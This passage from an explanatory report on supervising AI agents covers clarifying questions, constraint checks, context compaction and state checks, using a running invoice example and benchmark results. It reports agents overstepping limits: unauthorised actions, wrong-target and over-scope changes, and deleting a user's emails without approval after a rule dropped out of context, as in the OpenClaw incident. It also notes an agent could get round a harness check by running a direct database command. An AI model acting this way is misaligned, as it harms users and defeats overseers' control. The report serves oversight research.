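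A recent model can keep working when it clearly should ask. In the experiment that replaced the task description with "xxxx", *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. In the household, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next step, but in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object, a place or a procedure. So an agent seems least likely to ask when it is partway through a familiar sequence, such as when the invoices in a ledger are already selected and an archive command is on the screen.

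### How much the answers recover

Asking questions can recover much of the performance an agent loses when its instructions are incomplete. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use connected software tools, Pu and colleagues selected tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could always solve with the full instructions. It passed 47% of them when details were missing and 78% when it could also ask questions. On the software repairs, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% on the original tasks. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked questions on the repairs, and its pass rate did not improve.

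Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested a stricter arrangement in which the agent had to finish asking questions before it started building. They adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000 to the original freelancer. The agent was instructed to clarify important details with a simulated client, with no limit on the number of rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of tasks without questions, 49% with questions and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash achieved 5%, 39% and 71%. For both models, asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between working without questions and having the complete requirements. Across nine models that asked questions, success ranged from 39% to 67%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest.

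The simulated client knew every requirement, and a second model checked its replies before the agent saw them. A real supervisor may not know the answer or may answer carelessly, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

An agent can also misunderstand the answer. Li and colleagues copied the agent after the conversation and asked the copy what the client wanted, so that the test questions couldn't help the agent doing the work. Depending on the model, the copy was wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. In the invoice example, a 5% chance of misunderstanding the answer would add 3 expected minutes to the 2-minute question. The total of 5 minutes would still be far better than losing 18.

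Those test questions are effectively an intent check. The software met the requirement in 86.3% to 91.3% of cases when the copy answered correctly, compared with 33.9% to 68.4% when the copy answered wrongly. Asking an agent to explain a requirement again after a clarification is therefore worthwhile, although an agent that explains the requirement well may still fail to meet it.

### When the answer still helps

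Gulati and colleagues also measured how the value of an answer changes as the agent works. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from the simulated company and 18 software repairs. They ran four models more than 6,000 times in total, using one of them only on MCP-Atlas. In some runs the agent had the full instruction, and in others it never received the missing fact. In the rest, the user supplied the fact in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the model typically needed with a full instruction. One message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions, so the results do not depend on whether they noticed that a fact was missing.

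The table gives pass@3 as a proportion for each point at which the fact arrived.

| Tasks and missing fact | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
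| Software repairs, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Software repairs, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Software repairs, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Simulated company, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Simulated company, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal helped almost as much when it arrived at 10% of the work as when it was in the original instruction, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, meaning CSV, but without clarification the models chose JSON. An agent that received the answer at 10% produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already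 finished in the wrong format.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0)(1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(0) is the value of the information at the start, and *C*(*t*) is the share of work already committed at time *t*, meaning work that depends on the missing fact and that the agent cannot undo. If the information would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points at the start, it can add at most 20 once half the work is committed. The researchers expected commitment to a goal to build up early, because the first choice of approach affects all later work. They expected commitment to an input to grow more evenly, because only some steps use the data and agents can find part of it by exploring.

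The software repairs show how much this depends on whether the agent can redo its work. Information about the goal that arrived at 90% still raised pass@3 from 0.46 to 0.71, about two-thirds of the gain from a full instruction. If the bound holds, no more than about a third of the work was committed by then. That is plausible for code, because an agent can edit a file it has already written, though it can't take back an email to finance. The study did not measure *C* directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining the curves than for predicting them.

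On MCP-Atlas, input information lost value more slowly than goal information, though its initial benefit was smaller. Most of that benefit was gone by 30%, and at 90% agents did worse with the answer than without it. On the software repairs, input information helped at every point.

For constraints, only the software repairs are informative. On MCP-Atlas even the full instruction did not improve the results, and in the simulated company no agent passed any of the constraint tasks under any condition. On the repairs, pass@3 was 0.81 when the constraint arrived at 10%, 0.68 when it arrived at 90% and 0.56 when it never arrived. Late answers about goals and inputs also beat no answer on the repairs. These results conflict with the claim in the paper's abstract that answers of any type after the midpoint leave agents worse off than no answer at all. A supervisor who notices a gap late should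 generally still tell the agent.

These constraints were mostly requirements for the output. When a constraint forbids an action, an answer that arrives after the agent has taken that action cannot undo the breach. If the accounts manager mentions the audit rule after the agent has archived everything, the office may be able to restore the invoices, but the agent has already broken the rule.

The curves are rough, since each row of the table covers only 18 to 65 combinations of task and model. Some values exceed those for the full instruction, which could be chance, or a separate message may stand out more than the same fact inside a long prompt. In a formal test, late information produced a significant improvement only when it concerned goals or constraints, arrived within the first 30% of the work, and was given in tasks that agents could not otherwise solve. The researchers also found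 that models tended to succeed on the same tasks at the same injection points, and inferred that timing effects depend mainly on the task. But part of that agreement may reflect some tasks being harder for every model.

When the models decided when to ask, they asked rather late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work, and Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal at 50% added only 4 percentage points. But the models asked these questions in the simulated company, where the timing of goal information made no clear difference, so it is uncertain how much asking late hurt their results. GPT-5.2 asked in one case whether to use data for the fiscal quarter or the calendar quarter, which is the question the accounts manager would have wanted the agent to ask.

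Asking everything at the outset does not work either, because many gaps appear only once the agent has explored. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the database tasks without tools for inspecting the data, the share of hidden facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The best time for a question is therefore often after the agent has explored and before it has changed anything. In the invoice case, the agent could use read-only access to open the ledger, look for the firm's fiscal calendar and list the matching invoices, then ask its questions before archiving any of them. *SWE-Clar* uses much the same order, letting its agents inspect the project files during the conversation with the client. In the real conversations behind those jobs, an average of 69.2% of the requirements that clients disclosed after their first request came out in the first quarter of the exchange.

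### Clarifying before the work or correcting it afterwards

A supervisor could also let the agent try, look at the result and explain what went wrong. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, compared these approaches on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated desktop computer. They ran each task three times and measured how often all three runs succeeded, a stricter standard than pass@3, which requires only one success.

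The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the automatic grader would check. Separately, they let agents retry the original tasks up to five times after a failure. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others received an explanation of the mismatch from a simulated user.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified beforehand | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
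|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, one attempt with a clear instruction was about as reliable as several attempts with the original instruction. Kimi gained far more from retries, so ambiguity probably caused fewer of its failures. Even with clear instructions, all three models often failed at least one run in three. Those failures come from how the agent plans or carries out the task, so better questions would not fix them.

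Explanations after a failure did best for every model, but the comparison is uneven because the simulated user drew on the grader's signals and the record of the failed run, and the agent got extra attempts. A supervisor without a reliable grader has to notice the failure first. Explaining after a failure suits work that the agent can repeat on a copy, such as a draft or a change to code. It is a poor substitute for a clarifying question when the first attempt will break customers' links.

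### The cost of asking too much

Every question takes some of the supervisor's time and may stop the work until an answer arrives. Trinh and colleagues build this into their score, Ask-F1, which combines recall (the share of hidden facts that the agent asked about) with precision (the share of its questions that targeted a hidden fact):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that uncovers four of five hidden facts but asks 50 questions to do so has a precision of 8% and scores only 14.5%. The formula weights every fact and every question equally, but a supervisor would gladly accept several useless questions to prevent one disaster. The value-of-information rule can account for that preference.

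Pu and colleagues tested whether agents adjust to how disruptive a question would be. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in 300 trials on MCP-Atlas under each of several prompts. With no note about the user's availability, it asked 186 questions, and the answers raised its average progress score by 23.3 percentage points. When the prompt said the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, it asked 80 more questions (266), but the gain was only 2.3 points larger (25.6). When the prompt described the user as very busy, it asked 62 fewer questions (124), and the gain was 6.6 points smaller (16.7). A supervisor who tells an agent not to disturb them should expect it to guess more often.

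The number of questions is a poor guide to their usefulness. In Gulati and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Sonnet 4.5 but completed 3% of its tasks, compared with 11% for Sonnet. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra questions did harm. Pu and colleagues found signs of excessive questioning in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included a question, the highest rate of any model they tested. But they also found that agents often asked too little in failed runs.

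They count combining several requests in one question as a flaw, and it was the most common one, but it may not always be a flaw for the supervisor. In a run that Huang and colleagues recorded, an agent with an incomplete bank-filtering task asked in one message which company to look for, where to save the output and what format to use. Answering that message is probably less disruptive than answering three separate ones. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures this kind of disruption as the average number of turns an agent needs to obtain each missing fact. GPT5-Coder took 1.49 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.40.

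*CONTRA* (2026) describes coding agents that waste time asking about things the requirements already settle, while missing the questions they need to ask. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, the same test as in the value-of-information rule. With four models, it found the necessary questions more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

### Training agents to ask

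Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a hidden fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a reward at the end for the share of hidden facts it found. Under the per-question reward alone, asking a question raises the expected reward when it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the scheme favours asking. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of things to ask.

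This reward treats finding a fact as the aim. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward the effect of the answer instead. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights run by the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but would not help with the choice, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle it. They define the residual query value of a question as

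*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is what the agent might ask about. *Q* is the expected result if the agent asks and then continues, and *V* is the expected result if it continues as it normally would, including any questions it would ask later. To estimate the difference, the training system runs both versions several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. A small controller learns to predict the difference, and the agent learns from the results of the runs. In use, the agent asks only if the controller predicts a difference above zero.

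In principle, this partly addresses the problem of confident misunderstandings. The training signal comes from how often the agent fails when it proceeds without asking, so an agent can learn to ask in situations where it is confident but often wrong. However, it can learn this only for kinds of mistakes that occur in training. The controller can also choose only from topics that another component supplies, so it will not ask about audit rules if that component leaves them out.

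With the small model Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning benchmark it reached 63.72%, compared with 50.48% for the next-best training method and 26.74% for the untrained model. Most other gains were smaller. The trained agent still reached 59.49% on the travel tasks without the controller, so it had learned more than when to follow a prompt to ask. But in a separate test with missing information, it answered 48.37% of tasks correctly and resolved every necessary point in only 34.87%, so some of its correct answers still involved guesses. All the users were simulated, and the method requires replaying the same conversation with and without a question, which is hard to do with real people.

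Learning to ask will not help an agent that ignores what it is told. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* found that ordinary fine-tuning on recorded runs can make this worse, because the model can often predict the next action from its surroundings without consulting the task. During training, seven models generally paid less attention to the task description and more to the current observation. They also became more likely to repeat an old action after the researchers changed the task. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe but then put one in a drawer.

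The researchers added a penalty that discourages a model from assigning a recorded action the same probability under a different task. For Qwen3-8B, average success in unfamiliar settings rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. The improvement is modest, but the penalty addresses a failure that clarifying questions and correct restatements can't prevent.

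## Constraint checks: finding out which limits the agent thinks apply

Constraint checks look for errors that are hard to see because the agent can finish the job without any visible fault. Suppose the agent in the invoice case has the right quarter but archives some invoices under audit. The ledger accepts the change, finance receives correct totals, and the accounts manager learns of the mistake only when an auditor asks for a missing invoice.

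### Finished work that breaks a rule

*AM-Bench* (Huang et al.) measured how often this happens. Each of its 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and followed the rules, which were the same for every version and included rules the agent had not been given.

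| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a supervisor would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run had broken a rule. Completion rates are also a poor guide for choosing an agent. With ambiguous constraints, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower.

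The zero in the last row is weak evidence about whether agents respect rules, because nobody can expect an agent to obey a rule it had no way to learn. The ambiguous versions are a fairer test. In one scheduling task, the request still prohibited using clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions presented some profile tools as resources for submitting the work. An agent could have noticed the conflict and asked about it. Agents broke a rule in more than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints.

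Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column is an estimate. Whenever an agent asked for information, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This raised success by about 24 points when the goal was missing, but only about 3 when the constraints were missing or ambiguous. With missing constraints, success was zero before the replacement, so the gain is roughly the share of runs in which the agent asked times its success rate with complete information. A gain of 3.2 points at a success rate of 76.5% suggests that agents asked in only about 4% of those runs.

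Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that any question obtains all the missing information. For example, a question about a file format counts as if the answer had also revealed an access rule.

### Wrong targets and unauthorised actions

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents change when an instruction leaves the limits of a job unclear. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the routine work of building and running software systems, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Within each family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, but the prompts vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object and how much damage a mistake could do. Each family has 32 combinations of these factors, giving 2,208 prompts in total.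 The researchers tested five pairings of agent and model with confirmation requests turned off.

They counted two kinds of violation. A wrong-target action changes an object other than the intended one, as when the agent archives July's invoices instead of October's. An over-scope action goes further than the task requires, even if the target is right, as when the agent archives a whole folder to deal with a few invoices.

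Depending on the pairing, agents committed at least one violation in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. (The paper's abstract gives this range for all runs.) Most of the prompts were deliberately vague, so the range does not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main source of wrong-target actions, and agents were barely less ready to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. An accounts manager who mentions that the ledger is live therefore can't assume that the agent will stop to check which invoices the manager means.

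*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that tested whether agents stay within the authority a user has given them. The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Each task lists in advance the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix, but it also posts sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

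Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of these runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. Completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised action. Reasoning effort made little difference, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures in the agent's environment led to more unauthorised actions than malicious instructions planted in it (23.5% against 17.6%).

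Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so their results do not support their inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. However, the study misses any unauthorised actions it did not list in advance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is only an association, because an agent that is more careful on a given task may be more likely both to ask and to stay within its limits. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, which a busy supervisor might not do.

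### Unstated, lost and broken rules

These studies group together failures with different causes. An agent may exceed a limit because nobody stated it, because the agent lost or misread it, or because the agent knew it and exceeded it anyway. The agent's answer when a supervisor asks which limits apply will be different in each case.

| Cause | Invoice case | Agent's answer | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
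| Unstated rule | The manager never mentions audits | A list without the audit rule | A supervisor who notices the gap, or a question about planned side effects |
| Lost or misread rule | The manager states the rule, but it later drops out of the agent's context | A list without the rule, or with a wrong version of it | Comparing the list with the original instructions |
| Broken rule | The agent has the rule but archives the invoices anyway | The correct rule | Testing the actions themselves |

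A constraint check can miss an unstated rule because a supervisor who forgot to mention it may also fail to notice that it is missing from the agent's list. Sometimes the agent can find the rule elsewhere. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real programming sessions and found that 56% of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. The study counted requirements of every kind, so the share for limits alone may differ.

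The same study shows that agents often miss requirements they could have discovered. In one test task, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. The payment records show that the first attempt has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Across 64 tasks with discoverable requirements like this, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with a partial instruction than with a complete one. Some agents never opened the relevant record. Telling an agent which policy files and records to read is therefore better than asking it whether any other rules apply.

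Supervisors can use test cases to check for misread rules as well as ambiguous tasks. The agent may correctly list "do not archive invoices under audit" but think it covers only invoices flagged in the ledger, while the office keeps a separate audit register. The manager could name an invoice that is in the register but not flagged in the ledger, and ask whether the agent will archive it.

A constraint check is weakest against broken rules, which made up most of the constraint violations in the coding sessions Tang and colleagues studied. Such violations can be rare on short tasks with clear rules. In *AM-Bench*, agents with complete instructions broke a rule in 1.3% of runs.

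### When a rule drops out of context

An agent can lose a rule it was given earlier in a long session. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called context compaction. The summary usually preserves the task and its progress, but it may omit rules about how to do the work.

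This appears to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. According to Tom's Hardware, she asked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks. The agent began clearing her inbox anyway, and Yue told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down. Fortune (2026) quotes her saying she watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox".

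According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. She was not sure this was the whole explanation. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed something.

The agent later gave a different account. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent's answer about the rule: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence that the rule was in the agent's context when it deleted the emails, because Yue had just told it that it had done so without her approval, and it may also have been able to recover her earlier message. The summary the model was working from would be much better evidence, if the harness keeps a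 copy.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with another model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent reviewed a mailbox under the same kind of rule, and the harness compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the rule.

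The summaries kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was gone (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it remained (8%). When the user restated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One possible reason is that a summary can distort the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. A restated rule would conflict with that description. After a compaction, a supervisor should therefore ask the agent to describe both its task and its limits again.

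The problem also occurs outside email. When Wang and colleagues inserted rules into other long conversations and research sessions, the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of the rules on average. Stronger wording helped only somewhat. With one method, marking a rule as important raised its chance of being kept from 9.1% to 22.0%. Shorter sessions helped more. In one set of agent sessions, the better methods kept around 90% of the rules when the text was 10,000 tokens long.

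Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Each agent received a rule, worked through harmless tasks and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. No agent broke the rule while it was visible, but after one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A model may follow general norms from training even when nobody states them, but training does not give it an organisation's own rules, such as one about audited invoices.

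Chen also had some models write the summaries for others. The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek V4 Flash. So a supervisor who has tested an agent in one harness can't assume it will follow the rules in another.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

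Chen tested a remedy called constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a protected store, inserts the exact words back into the context after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. This brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, agents still completed 99% of similar actions that the rules allowed, so pinning did not make them refuse legitimate work.

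Pinning works only for a rule that the harness can quote. It can preserve "do not archive invoices under audit", but not an unwritten limit that everyone in the office takes for granted. Telling the agent to remember a rule is not a substitute for pinning it. After the inbox incident, OpenClaw said it had saved a rule to its memory requiring approval before action. In Chen's experiments, compaction raised violations by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry, almost as much as the 50 points when it came from a user's message. Compaction made no difference to violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

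Wang and colleagues used a small language model to identify the rules. It reads each of the user's messages and copies any rule into a separate list, which the harness adds to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules in their three settings. Agents chose the compliant answer about 95% of the time with the list and 54% without it. The questions had only two possible answers, so 54% is close to chance. Because the model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a rule that the agent found in a policy file.

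A supervisor who can't change the harness can keep a short list of rules, paste it in by hand after each compaction, and ask the agent to compare its next actions with the list.

### Listing permitted, forbidden and unknown changes

A supervisor can make a constraint check more demanding by asking about specific changes instead of asking for the rules in general:

1. The agent inspects the system with read-only access and lists everything its plan would change.
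2. It marks each change as permitted, forbidden or unknown, and quotes the instruction or policy behind every "permitted" and "forbidden".
3. The supervisor checks the quotations and decides the unknowns.
4. The agent treats anything still unknown as forbidden.

The quotation matters because an agent may mistake access for permission. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that can delete files is not necessarily authorised to delete them. In the invoice case, the agent could quote the manager's message to justify moving paid invoices and emailing the totals. If it also planned to delete the originals, it would have nothing to quote and would have to mark the deletion as unknown.

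This still may not expose the audit rule, because the agent can quote "archive last quarter's paid invoices" and mark the whole batch as permitted. The supervisor can ask it to look for differences within the batch that the instruction doesn't mention. If the ledger has an audit field, the agent might report that 14 of 212 invoices carry an audit flag and that it has found no rule about them. That may remind the manager of the forgotten rule. The agent should make this check before it changes anything.

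The fourth step follows a principle from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018). The paper divides the features of the agent's surroundings into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the uncertain features alone until the user gives permission. This protects the user, but it can leave the agent with a slow plan or none at all. Asking about every uncertain feature would be tedious, so the rest of the method works out which questions are worth asking.

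### Asking about planned side effects

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. Two slower routes each require the robot to move a box and open a door. The slowest route goes around the boxes but still uses the door. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds a dirty carpet, a moved box or an open door. The room also has another box and another door that are not on any useful route.

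The robot first assumes that every uncertain change is allowed, finds its best plan and lists what that plan would change, in this case the carpet. It then assumes that the carpet is off limits, finds the next-best plan and adds a box and a door to the list. It repeats this with different combinations of forbidden changes until no new side effects appear. The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot never asks about the other box and door, because no answer could lead it to a plan that changes them.

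If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret:

MR(*q*) = max<sub>*q*′,*c*</sub> [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)]

Here *q* is the question the robot is considering, *q*′ is any other question of the same size, and *c* is the set of changes the user would in fact allow. The term *u*(*q*, *c*) is the value of the best plan the robot could safely follow after asking *q*. MR(*q*) is therefore the most the robot could lose by asking *q* instead of a better question.

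Suppose the agent in the invoice case knows three ways to do the archiving and may ask one question:

| Plan | Time | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move the invoices | 10 minutes | Breaks customers' links |
| Move them and redirect the links | 25 minutes | Changes the customer website |
| Copy them and leave the originals in place | 60 minutes | None |

If the agent asks about the links, the worst case is that they must keep working but it could have changed the website. It then uses the 60-minute plan when asking about the website would have led to the 25-minute one, a regret of 35 minutes. If it asks about the website, the worst case is that the website is off limits but it could have broken the links. It then takes 60 minutes instead of 10, a regret of 50 minutes. So it should ask about the links. Unlike the value-of-information rule, this calculation doesn't need the probability of each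 answer, which an overconfident agent might get wrong.

The researchers tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search wherever the two could be compared, and it needed much less computing time as the questions covered more features. A simpler method that built up the question step by step did nearly as well for small questions. Another paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

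Both the example and the experiments make the strong assumption that the agent knows exactly what each action will change and is uncertain only about what the user will accept. The agent in the invoice case believes that customers' links will keep working after it moves the invoices, so it would see no side effect to ask about. Asking about planned side effects can reveal unstated preferences, but only a prediction check can show that the agent is wrong about the effects.

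### Testing actions against written rules

A rule written in code can stop a forbidden action whatever the agent believes. For the audit rule, the harness would work as follows:

1. The agent proposes to archive a set of invoices.
2. Before the command runs, the harness looks up each invoice number in the audit register.
3. If any number is there, the harness blocks the command and tells the agent why.
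4. After an allowed command, the harness compares the ledger with its earlier state to see whether anything else has changed.

Several of the benchmarks use tests like these to score agents. Chen's program checks each proposed action for an email address outside the company or a purchase above $100. Ji and colleagues compare the system before and after each run, using a list of objects the agent should change and a list of objects it must leave alone. Huang and colleagues search the action log for access to prohibited sources. These programs measure violations rather than prevent them. A harness could apply Chen's test before an action takes effect, but the other two find a breach only after it has happened.

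Such a test works for unstated, lost and broken rules if someone has written the rule into the harness. It does not correct the agent's misunderstanding, so the agent may propose the same forbidden action again or look for another way to get the same result. For example, if the harness checks only the archive command, the agent might move an audited invoice with a direct database command. Checking the state of the ledger would reveal the move only after it had happened.

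Coded tests also work poorly for rules that depend on meaning. A program can easily check who will receive an email, but not whether a forum post gives away something confidential. For actions that need interpretation, the study behind the 19.2% figure used a language model as the judge. A human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on authorisation in 97 of 100 runs. That is accurate enough to compare agents, but a judge that gets 3% of cases wrong could still let through a serious breach or block legitimate work.

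Permission can also change during a conversation. Deleting Yue's emails would have been acceptable after she approved the agent's suggestions, but not before. A program that checks only the delete command can't distinguish these cases. The harness could require a recorded confirmation for each deletion, as *Authorization Closure Graph* proposes for customer-service agents.

Finally, a test depends on accurate, up-to-date data. If auditors add an invoice to their register on Thursday and the harness is still using Monday's copy, the test will let the agent archive that invoice.

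## State checks: comparing the agent's account with the actual situation

In a state check, the supervisor can ask the agent where it is working, what it has done and what remains. Checking each answer requires different outside evidence.

| Question | Possible answer in the invoice case | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where are you working? | "In the test copy of the ledger" | The server's own name and address, the account in use, and a record that exists only in the live ledger |
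| What have you done? | "I archived 212 invoices and emailed the totals" | The action log, a comparison of the ledger before and after, and the sent email |
| What remains? | "Nothing" | A list of the results the task requires, each looked up in the system |

An agent that works through a command line produces much of this evidence as it runs. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists exit codes, file differences, logs and process output. Each of these shows only part of what happened. An exit code, for example, normally shows whether a command reported an error, but a command that archives invoices in the wrong ledger may report none.

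Remaining work is the hardest to check, because logs only record what has already happened. The supervisor therefore needs a list of the results the task should produce. If the agent writes that list, it may leave out the same things it left out of the work. In the invoice case, the accounts manager would check whether every paid invoice from the quarter is in the archive and whether finance has received the email.

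### Which ledger are you connected to?

The accounts manager could check the agent's location in four steps:

1. The manager asks which ledger the agent is connected to and tells it to answer without using any tools. It replies, "The test copy."
2. The manager asks what that answer is based on. The agent replies that the connection is called "ledger-test".
3. The harness asks the database server for its own name and address and shows the manager the raw output. The address belongs to the live server.
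4. The manager looks for a fact that differs between the two ledgers. The firm last refreshed the test copy on Sunday, and a colleague entered an invoice this morning. A search through the agent's connection finds that invoice, so the ledger is live.

The answer in step 1 doesn't establish where the agent is, but it shows the manager what the agent believed. If the agent had read the connection first, it would have answered "the live ledger", and the manager would not have learned that it had been planning for a test copy. Its plan might still include steps that are harmless only on a copy, such as skipping a backup, and the manager now knows to check for them.

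Agents do make mistakes about location. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents deployed the wrong page to a live site and committed work to the wrong branch. The broader category that includes these mistakes, damage to a project's state rather than its code, made up 18.51% of the 1,372 episodes in which an agent damaged something.

### The PocketOS deletion

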